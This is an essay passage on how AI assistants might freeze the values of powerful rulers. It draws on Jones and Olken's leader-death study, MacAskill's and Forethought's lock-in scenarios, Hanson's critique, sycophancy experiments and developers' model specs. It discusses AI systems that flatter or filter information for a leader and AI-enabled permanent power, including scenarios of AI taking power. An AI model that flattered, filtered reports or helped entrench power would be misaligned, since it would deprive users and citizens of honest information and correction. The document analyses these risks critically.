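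Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, recorded how national leaders in 130 countries left power from 1945, or independence if later, to 2000. Of 1,184 departures, 310 followed a lost election, 178 followed a term limit, and 222 were coups or other removals. Only 105 leaders, about 9%, died in office, but death matters most where leaders can't be voted out.

To find out how much a change of leader matters, Jones and Olken studied 57 leaders who died of illness or in accidents. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, whereas other changes of leader often happen because the economy is bad. For each leader, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. They then checked whether the change was unusually large for that country.

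Mozambique is one of Jones and Olken's most dramatic cases. Samora Machel set up a one-party communist state in 1975 and nationalised all private land. The economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year until he died in a plane crash in 1986. His successor, Joaquim Chissano, moved towards free markets, multi-party elections and peace with the rebels, and growth after Machel's death averaged 2.4% a year. Chissano came from the same party, so the country changed its policies without a revolution or a defeat. We don't know whether Machel would eventually have adopted the same policies, and Jones and Olken warn that any single case may be a coincidence.

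Across all 57 deaths, changes in growth had about 31% more variance than usual. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than another adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Growth changed significantly after the deaths of 29 autocrats, and among autocrats the same difference in leader quality adds an estimated 2.1 points. They found no clear change after the deaths of 22 democratic leaders, though a sample that small could hide a modest one. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest for the nine who ruled without political parties.

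These results suggest that a leader's death has a powerful effect where other checks on leaders are weak, but that the changes it brings are not improvements on average. Growth was as likely to get worse as better, and the average change was close to zero. Growth also did not improve more after the deaths of long-serving leaders, although we might expect it to if long rule usually made leaders worse.

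Changes in growth are also weak evidence of changes in values, because a new leader may be more competent or luckier than the last one and share all his convictions. Jones and Olken found that inflation changed after autocrats died, but found no unusual change in armed conflict, where a ruler's values might matter more. Their study supports the claim that it matters who rules, but provides little evidence about how often a new ruler has different moral values.

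### Which endings AI might remove

MacAskill and the Forethought report by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman together describe how advanced AI could weaken each of the things that ended pauses in the past. The last column lists some ways a pause could still end.

| What used to end a pause | How advanced AI might prevent it | What might still go wrong for the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Medicine stops ageing, or a close digital imitation of the ruler takes over | She might choose to give up power |
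| A successor with other values | The ruler chooses the values of those who come after her | Her methods might not produce the values she intended |
| Rebellion | Loyal AI systems do the work of soldiers and police and watch for resistance | Somebody else might gain control of those systems |
| Defeat | One power dominates the world, or defence becomes far easier than attack | A new weapon might favour attackers |
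| Economic failure | AI advisers predict problems and prevent most mistakes | Advisers might share a mistake that none of them can detect |

MacAskill illustrates the first of these by imagining that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AI system to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have filled the party leadership, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely if nobody outside it interfered.

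New generations may matter for moral progress even in a democracy. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances because older scientists die, rather than because they change their minds. If morality works the same way, people who could choose the values of their children, or of the AI systems they create, might stop moral progress even without a dictator.

Preventing economic failure is the most awkward case because it is plainly good. An assistant that had warned Khrushchev early enough could have saved Ryazan's farmers from ruin. But a ruler whose policies never visibly fail loses one of the few experiences that might make her question what she wants. An honest and capable assistant, of the kind Herd hopes for, would prevent such failures more thoroughly than a flatterer, whose bad advice would eventually cause trouble.

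Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman focus mainly on what is possible. They think it more likely than not that an institution run by AI systems could prevent nearly all unwanted changes in its own values. Their best guess is that such an institution, once it dominated the world, could also hold off every human rival. But they acknowledge that very few people may want to build an institution whose goals they couldn't later change, and that people who think for long enough may mostly come to agree about what is good.

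If the second possibility is right and careful thought leads everyone to much the same values, only those who avoid careful thought could keep very different ones. Finnveden and his co-authors have in mind institutions that refuse to investigate certain questions, and they hope that few would. In passive freezing, a ruler might not refuse at all, but she may never get round to investigating because her assistant keeps her comfortable.

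MacAskill isn't confident that the events he describes will happen, but he expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be. He thinks most of that reduction will come from causes other than human extinction or AI systems taking power from people. He also thinks it reasonably likely that a single country or alliance will come to dominate the world in the decades after AI matches human abilities. These are one philosopher's judgments, and history can't test them because nobody has yet had the technologies they depend on.

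Even a deliberate attempt to preserve values could fail. Wei Dai, commenting on a summary of the Forethought report, imagined a civilisation committed to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds a seemingly convincing argument for a more efficient method, but the argument exploits a flaw in how all its AI systems reason, and the new method produces something other than pleasure. Finnveden broadly agreed that this could happen to a civilisation that keeps thinking about its values. He suggested repeating the reasoning under many different conditions and having many people and AI systems review it. An unnoticed error like this could end a pause in moral change, but the resulting change needn't be an improvement.

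### Whether rivals would end it anyway

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any of this amounts to lock-in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that living forever guarantees neither power nor stable values. Immortal beings could keep competing. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change a great deal. Software that nobody deletes still changes and decays.

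Hanson sees two ways in which values might still stop changing. Competition could eventually make the "fittest" values the most common, or a single power with stable values could take over the world and impose them on everyone else. MacAskill's most dramatic warnings are about a takeover. Hanson finds only one plausible route to a takeover in MacAskill's book, in which a single AI system improves so fast that it soon outclasses all of humanity, and he considers that unlikely. Even if a power did rule the whole Earth, he expects it would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so it wouldn't rule forever.

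Hanson is right that immortality isn't enough to make a pause in moral change permanent. But firms and nations are poor evidence about an immortal ruler, because their members leave and die, and competitors punish them for falling behind. He also points out that people change their values during their lives, but they do so while others argue with them and their plans go wrong. A ruler with an agreeable assistant and no rivals could lack all of these pressures.

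MacAskill's later essay contains two possible answers to the point about rivals. One is that rivals might survive but be unable to defeat each other. If defence became much easier than attack, each ruler could keep her territory whatever her values were. MacAskill thinks this could happen if people settle other star systems and those systems prove very hard to conquer. He acknowledges that castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage. Rivals could also compete by attracting or persuading a ruler's people, but a ruler whose machines do all the work might not care if people left.

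The other answer is what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure the following forty. Suppose it has a 5% chance of losing power during each of these stages. It would have a 60% chance of surviving ten of them, which would take more than 10,000 years, but it would almost certainly fall eventually. If it instead halved the risk at every stage, from 5% to 2.5%, then 1.25% and so on, it would have about a 90% chance of never falling. These percentages are invented, but they show how a government could last forever even if rivals were still possible at first, provided the risk they posed shrank fast enough.

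Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also list aliens as an exception. A billion years would still be about 40 million human generations, so people living under such a power would gain little from knowing it would eventually end.

MacAskill would like humanity to reflect for a long time before it makes any irreversible choice, with institutions that keep one set of values from crowding out the rest. Hanson fears that an authority strong enough to arrange this could itself stop values from changing.

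### The argument from many chances

Even if rivals can't be relied on to end the pause, the ruler might end it herself. Herd's critic doubted that a comfortable ruler would stay curious, but suppose she does, and each year she has a 1% chance of beginning to reflect seriously on her values. She then has a 63% chance of starting within a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Immortality would seem to help, because she will almost certainly start if she lives long enough.

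The trouble, as the critic also warned, is that she may get round to something else first. She might hand her government to AI systems that enforce her present rules permanently, accept a change to her brain that removes her doubts, or deliberately make herself unable to question her convictions. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that she makes a choice of this kind, and that she never does both in the same year. In a year when either happens, it is three times as likely to be the irreversible choice. The chance that reflection comes first, if she lives long enough for one of them to happen, is therefore:

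1% / (1% + 3%) = 1/4

Her lifespan doesn't appear in the formula. A longer life gives her more chances both to reflect and to make reflection impossible. The table shows the result over time.

| Years in power | Chance she has begun to reflect if nothing can stop her | Chance she has begun to reflect before an irreversible choice | Chance the irreversible choice came first | Chance neither has happened |
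|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 8% | 25% | 66% |
| 30 | 26% | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| 100 | 63% | 25% | 74% | 2% |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | 25% | 75% | Almost 0% |

Nobody has measured either rate, so the numbers are only illustrative. If the rates were swapped, reflection would come first 75% of the time. The result also depends on both rates staying constant and on each year being independent of the last, and neither assumption would probably hold for real rulers.

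The danger might be concentrated in an early period, when the technology is new and the ruler's enemies are still around. If the 3% annual chance of an irreversible choice lasted only thirty years, she would have a 47% chance of reflecting first. If she couldn't make an irreversible choice for the first thirty years but faced the 3% chance every year after that, the figure would be about 45%. The delay helps because it gives her thirty chances to reflect before the risk begins.

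Independence between years is an even bigger assumption, because some people may never be inclined to reflect. Suppose half of all possible rulers have a 2% chance each year of starting to reflect and the other half have no chance. The average is still 1%, but the chance that a ruler picked at random starts within a century falls from 63% to 43%. It can never rise above 50%, however long the ruler has, because half of possible rulers never start. This weakens the argument from many chances even if rulers can't make any irreversible choices.

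One event could also affect both rates. After surviving an assassination attempt, a ruler might ask herself why anyone would want her dead, or she might put AI systems permanently in charge of her security. Even if she begins to reflect, she might not end up with better values, and she might still decide to make her values permanent.

### What she brings to an irreversible choice

Passive freezing may make reflection rarer and irreversible choices more common. MacAskill expects a world dictator to reflect less than other people, because moral progress often depends on open debate, and she would never have to justify herself or even hear an opposing view. He grants that she might still choose to reflect or to give up power. But he also points out that rulers have tried to entrench themselves throughout history, and that someone sure of her values could think it reckless not to, for example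 if she believed her successors might be fascists.

A person who has changed her mind about something important knows that she could be wrong again, which gives her a reason to avoid irreversible choices. A ruler whose assistant has kept her certain for decades lacks that experience or has half forgotten it. To use invented numbers, if freezing her values halved her yearly chance of reflecting to 0.5% and raised her yearly chance of making an irreversible choice to 4%, reflection would come first only 11% of the time. This effect is a plausible guess, since no experiment has tested whether certainty makes people more eager to bind the future.

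Passive freezing may only delay moral change. If the ruler dies, loses an election or begins to question her values late in life, people will have lived under those unexamined values for longer than they should have, and some of the harm to them will be irreparable, but she or her successor can still do better. This is the likely outcome for a prime minister with a present-day assistant. Passive freezing could become permanent by itself only if neither death nor politics could end her rule and she never stopped being comfortable with her values.

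The greater danger is a temporary pause during which someone makes an irreversible choice. Without such a choice, a pause of twenty years does no harm to the distant future, but people may not realize at the time that a choice is irreversible. For example, a prime minister in her eleventh year in office might approve rules for AI systems that will police every march from then on. The rules would put order before protest because she did when she took office, and her assistant would have drafted them exactly as she wanted.

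## Which assistants and rules would keep a powerful user open to correction?

A prime minister who wants to stay open to correction can change how she uses her assistant. If she doesn't, its developer can build one that challenges her anyway, and if she turns that feature off, other people can still contradict or replace her. Each of these remedies requires less of her than the one before. Some address flattery, some address the filtering of what she reads, and a few address the assistant doing tasks she would learn from doing herself.

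### Asking instead of telling

The easiest habit is to ask questions instead of stating opinions. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, tested how much this helps. It used 40 yes-or-no questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. It also turned each question into ten statements that made the claim or its opposite, ranging from a plain assertion to "I am convinced that". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered all 440 prompts ten times. Two AI models graded the answers from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

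Answers to questions showed almost no sycophancy, while answers to statements were 24 percentage points more sycophantic. Sycophancy also rose with the user's certainty, and was higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes". The prime minister is certain and speaks in the first person, so her usual way of talking would draw the most sycophancy.

Dubois and colleagues also tried several ways of handling statements. The estimates below come from their statistical model and have no natural unit, but lower numbers mean less sycophancy:

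| What the answering model received | Estimated effect on sycophancy |
|---|---|
| The statement, with no remedy | 1.13 |
| The statement, with an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The statement, with an instruction to rephrase it as a question first | 0.16 |
| Only a question, which another model had made from the statement | −0.55 |

Telling a model not to flatter therefore helped less than having it rephrase the statement. The last method may have worked best because the answering model never saw what the user believed. A private secretary could similarly pass on the prime minister's questions without her opinions, though this would help less if the assistant remembered those opinions from earlier work.

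These were single exchanges about hobbies, relationships and health. AI models wrote the prompts and graded the answers. The median score was only 1, so most answers contained little flattery to remove.

The wording of a question can also reveal which answer the user wants. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. Many newer models said yes less often when the user ended with "right?" than when she asked neutrally. But when she stated her choice before a neutral question, as in "I've settled on Willow," agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average across all of them. One version of GPT-5.6 agreed 28 points less often when she ended with "right?" and 48 points more often when she stated her choice first.

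Developers may have trained these models to resist one familiar way of seeking agreement, although Parikh's tests can't show whether they did. A prime minister who notices that her assistant isn't swayed when she adds "right?" could easily conclude that it isn't swayed by her opinions in general.

Sounding unsure didn't help either. Parikh tried three ways of putting each choice and recorded how often the models said yes:

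| How the user put the choice | Neutral question | Ending in "right?" | Ending in "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Willow the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same question, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Willow?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Models may have read "maybe?" as asking only whether Willow could be the better choice, which is easier to agree with. The neutral column is more useful to the prime minister. Parikh asked about both options in each pair, so an average of 71% means the models often approved both. If the prime minister asks whether she should keep the three-week notice period for marches, she may get a yes, but she might also have got a yes if she had asked about one week. Naming both options in the question lowered the approval rate, although Parikh couldn't distinguish a no from a refusal to choose. The prime minister would probably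 learn most by asking for the best case for each option.

Asking good questions does little to counter filtering, because the user has to know what to ask about. If she doesn't know that the father wrote a letter, she won't know to ask about it.

### A second assistant, and work she keeps for herself

She could also have a second assistant argue the other side of every important decision. The quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues give this some support, since people who talked to a critical chatbot were less sure they were right than people who talked to one that agreed with them.

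But she might discount the second assistant's objections because she knows she told it to disagree. Constant opposition may also help her less than a fair sample of the evidence would. In the number puzzle by Batista and Griffiths, random examples helped people more than contradicting ones did. A skilled opponent could also talk her out of a sound conviction, because AI systems persuade people about as well with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

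The second assistant would need its own access to her mail and reports. If it read only the first assistant's summaries, it could argue well and still never mention the letter. Choosing an assistant from a different developer would also help, because the two would be less likely to overlook the same things.

Neither habit helps when the assistant acts for her. In that case she has to keep doing some of the work herself, perhaps by answering a few letters each week and attending the meetings with the police union. This remedy takes the most effort, and she will be tempted to drop it when she is busy. She will also tend to delegate the tasks she finds unpleasant, which are often the ones that might have changed her mind.

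### Building friction into the assistant

A developer could spare her some of this effort. Tomašev and colleagues suggest combining adaptive alignment, which weakens the assistant's pull when the user falls behind, with a value model that updates quickly. The assistant needs both because, when they weakened only its pull in a simulated shock, the value model stayed close to the user's old values and pulled her back towards them after she had adapted. Faster updating largely prevented this.

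They warn that rapid updating could also make the assistant swing back and forth. If the prime minister is furious on the evening after a riot, her assistant might be recommending curfews the next morning. And fast updating can't help someone who never changes her mind, because the assistant has nothing new to learn.

A deeper difficulty with adaptive alignment is that the assistant must detect when its user has fallen behind. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a real system would have to rely on indirect signals. For a prime minister, these might be polls, complaints and resignations. If her country turned against the right to protest, such signals could lead the assistant to stop supporting her defence of that right just when she needed the support.

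The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that someone whose values change over time should give weight to her past, present and expected future selves. An assistant that learns only from her past gives her future self no weight. But nobody knows what she will value in ten years, and an assistant that acted on a guess could make the guess come true.

Unrequested dissent avoids some of these problems because the assistant can raise an objection without deciding what she should conclude. Anderson and colleagues want developers to offer a mode in which the user picks the assistant's role: a concierge that does what she asks, a collaborator that thinks the matter through with her, or a coach that challenges her. The assistant has to give reasons when it pushes back, and she can overrule it. They would judge this mode by later outcomes, such as whether users regretted their decisions, and would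 add limits to protect other people.

The proposal is meant for ordinary users who want help with their lives, and it is supported by argument rather than by tests. Regret would be a poor measure for the prime minister, because someone whose values have frozen may never regret anything. Limits that protect other people matter more in her case.

Anderson and colleagues warn that people may resist heavy-handed guidance. She would also learn to ignore the assistant's objections if it dissented too often. Suppose one in five of her bills has a serious flaw. If the assistant objects to 80% of the flawed bills and 10% of the sound ones, two thirds of its objections are justified. If it objects to every flawed bill and 60% of the sound ones, only 29% are justified, and she will probably stop reading them. Later events sometimes show which objections to bills were right, but they seldom do this for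 objections about values, so a developer would struggle to find the right amount of dissent.

A record of what the assistant left out would address filtering more directly. A complete record is of little use to someone who hired an assistant because she couldn't read everything, but a random sample could work. Suppose that 212 complaints about policing arrive each month and that ten of them would trouble her. If she reads five chosen at random each month, she has a 22% chance of seeing at least one of the ten in a given month, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one over a year. The selection has to be random, because an assistant that picked "representative" complaints would be filtering again.

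She could still read the father's letter and feel nothing, but other people could use the full record even if she didn't. An auditor might notice that letters from one part of the country never reached her desk. The letter writers' privacy would limit who could see the record, and she might start to handle sensitive matters outside the system.

### What developers' published rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave, OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in Claude's constitution.

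The Decoder reported that when OpenAI expanded the Model Spec in February 2025, it wanted its models to act as "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the models should give critical feedback but avoid steering users with an agenda. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update that clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. That could help when the prime minister assumes that foreigners pay for the protests, but it helps less when she assumes that order comes first.

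Users and developers could override most of the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. The blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Don't be sycophantic" among the user-level rules, which rank no higher than a user's own instructions. This apparently means that a prime minister who was tired of criticism could ask the assistant for less of it.

Anthropic asks Claude to consider "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests" (Storyboard18, *Anthropic updates Claude's 'Constitution' with sharper focus on ethics and safety*). According to hugobowne's summary, *Claude's Constitution*, Claude's helpfulness should come from care rather than a drive to please, and Claude should be free of "epistemic cowardice". This gives Claude a reason to mention the father's letter unasked. But Anthropic also wants Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults capable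 of deciding what is good for them" (The Decoder, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter*), which is a reason to drop the subject once she has heard it.

Both companies oppose flattery and want to leave decisions to the user. Anthropic's wording gives its model more room to consider what would be good for her, while OpenAI's puts more weight on what she has asked for. Neither set of rules guarantees how a model behaves. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude may not always live up to the document, and the company did find flattery in 9% of guidance conversations.

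Some of the rules would constrain a very powerful user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) commits the company to never letting its models facilitate acts of violence such as crimes against humanity. Anthropic forbids Claude to "kill or disempower" humanity, according to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026). Anthropic also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks. These rules concern what a ruler does with an assistant. They could stop Claude from helping a prime minister cancel an election, but they don't address an elected leader who governs lawfully and has stopped reconsidering their values.

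The published rules may also be weakest where such a leader works. OpenAI promises never to use system messages, the standing instructions behind a chatbot, to intentionally compromise objectivity, but *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) limits this promise to products OpenAI runs itself, such as ChatGPT. It wouldn't cover an assistant a contractor built on OpenAI's models for the prime minister's office. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also notes that some models for specialized uses don't fully fit it. Governments are obvious customers for specialized models, so the prime minister could have less protection against flattery than an ordinary subscriber.

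### People she can't configure

Institutions require the least effort from her, since they can work even if she does nothing to stay open-minded. One option is to give certain critics a guaranteed hour with her each month, without the assistant summarizing what they say. This addresses both flattery and filtering, but the Ryazan affair shows how it can fail. Evtiukhin's warning reached Moscow, but his own district leader then made him back down. Critics need protection from the people they accuse, and someone other than the accused has to investigate their claims.

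Machiavelli recommended advisers who spoke only about what the prince asked. Independent advisers who have fixed terms, choose their own subjects and answer to parliament could help more. But hearing from them may not be enough. In the study by Park and colleagues, flattered chief executives heard bad news roughly as often as others did but changed strategy less. The prime minister might listen politely to an adviser and then ask the assistant what it thinks of him.

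A free press criticizes an elected leader whether or not she asks for it. If her assistant summarizes the newspapers for her, it may soften much of the criticism, but voters still read the original and can remove her from office.

Term limits restrict how long other people have to live with a leader's convictions, though they don't make her more open to correction. Jones and Olken found that the deaths of autocrats and of democratic leaders had different effects, which fits the idea that institutions reduce how much one leader matters.

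An AI assistant adds a new way for term limits to fail, because a leader's successor might inherit hers. He would then get his briefings from a system that had spent ten years learning what she considered important. A handover rule could require officials to archive her records and delete the assistant's model of her values, so that he starts with an assistant that has not learned what either of them likes to hear.

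### The user can remove the remedy

A ruler who can choose or reconfigure her assistant can remove any remedy built into it. Users tend to prefer assistants that agree with them, and few developers would want to lose a government as a customer. Even a ruler with good motives might switch off the dissent during a crisis, when she needs quick answers, and never think to switch it back on. A ruler without rivals, like the one Herd describes, can also dismiss the advisers, close the newspapers and abolish the term limits, so every remedy lasts only as long as she wants it to.

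Making dissent the default is part of the answer. Anderson and colleagues propose a mode that users opt into, but the rulers who need it most may be the least likely to choose it. A default would reach every leader who had never thought about the matter, and these are the people passive freezing mostly threatens. A leader who hates criticism enough could still change the setting, but she would then have made a decision, which might never have happened without the default, and which her colleagues could object to and she could look back on.

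The assistant could notify the cabinet or a parliamentary committee whenever she turned the dissent off. She would then have to explain the decision, but only if the cabinet dared to question her.

She could also consent in advance to hearing the assistant's objections for her whole term. She might do this in her first week in office, before she gets used to comfort, and agree that switching the objections off requires a month's notice and a colleague's signature. The delay would protect her from a rash decision, but not from a settled wish to be left alone. The arrangement would fail completely if she also controlled the colleague or the people who maintain the software.

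Such an agreement is awkward because a person who binds her later self is acting a little like a zealot who locks in his faith. It seems defensible if it fixes only what she will hear, leaves her free to reject all of it, and expires with her term. She also needs a way out of it if the objections prove useless.

### The developer gains influence

An assistant built to make a ruler question her values gives power to its developer. The developer decides which of her convictions the assistant questions, how often, and which objections it makes sound most convincing. A prime minister might soften her policy on protest marches because engineers in another country care more about protest than her voters do. Those engineers are unelected and might not realise that they had influenced her policy.

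OpenAI has a similar worry about its own role. It writes that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to decide which instructions to follow based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society. Tomašev and colleagues show the effect by extending their model so that developers give every assistant the same central values. Different communities' values then move closer together, even if their members hardly influence each other directly. If several governments used the same assistant, its developer could narrow the range of values among the world's leaders while trying to keep each of them open-minded.

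This objection conflicts with the previous one, because anything that makes dissent harder for the ruler to remove also makes the developer's influence harder to remove. One way to ease the conflict is to let neither of them control the dissent. A parliament could require the prime minister to hear serious objections to her major decisions, and its own staff could choose the subjects, so that the developer supplied only the software.

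The assistant could also give reasons for dissent without steering her. It would show her the justice minister's objections in full and in his own words, say who else shares them, and explain why it is raising them now. It would include the best replies to those objections, leave the decision to her, and not keep raising the subject until she gave in. It would do the same for the leader of the opposition, showing him the police chief's objections to his plans.

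Developers could test whether an assistant manages this by building two versions that follow the same rules for dissent but have different political outlooks, and giving them to similar users. If the two groups' values moved in different directions, the assistants' outlooks would be influencing them. If both groups moved in the same direction, the assistants' reasons might have persuaded them, or both versions might share an unnoticed slant.

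Every assistant steers its user to some extent, because it has to choose which objections to raise. Publishing its instructions for disagreeing with the user would at least let journalists and rival parties check them for slant. If a politician agrees in advance to be challenged, the arrangement is fairer to her, but she can't consent for her voters, who should also know what her assistant has been told to question.

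A developer also influences a powerful user's values by building an assistant that never questions them. This reinforces the convictions she already has, so she is unlikely to complain, and outsiders will find it harder to see than a published list of objections. An assistant that objects is the better choice in a country where people can inspect that list and vote against a leader who follows it. Its advantage is less clear under a ruler whom nobody can remove, because the developer, whom nobody could remove either, might be the only one left who could make her listen.
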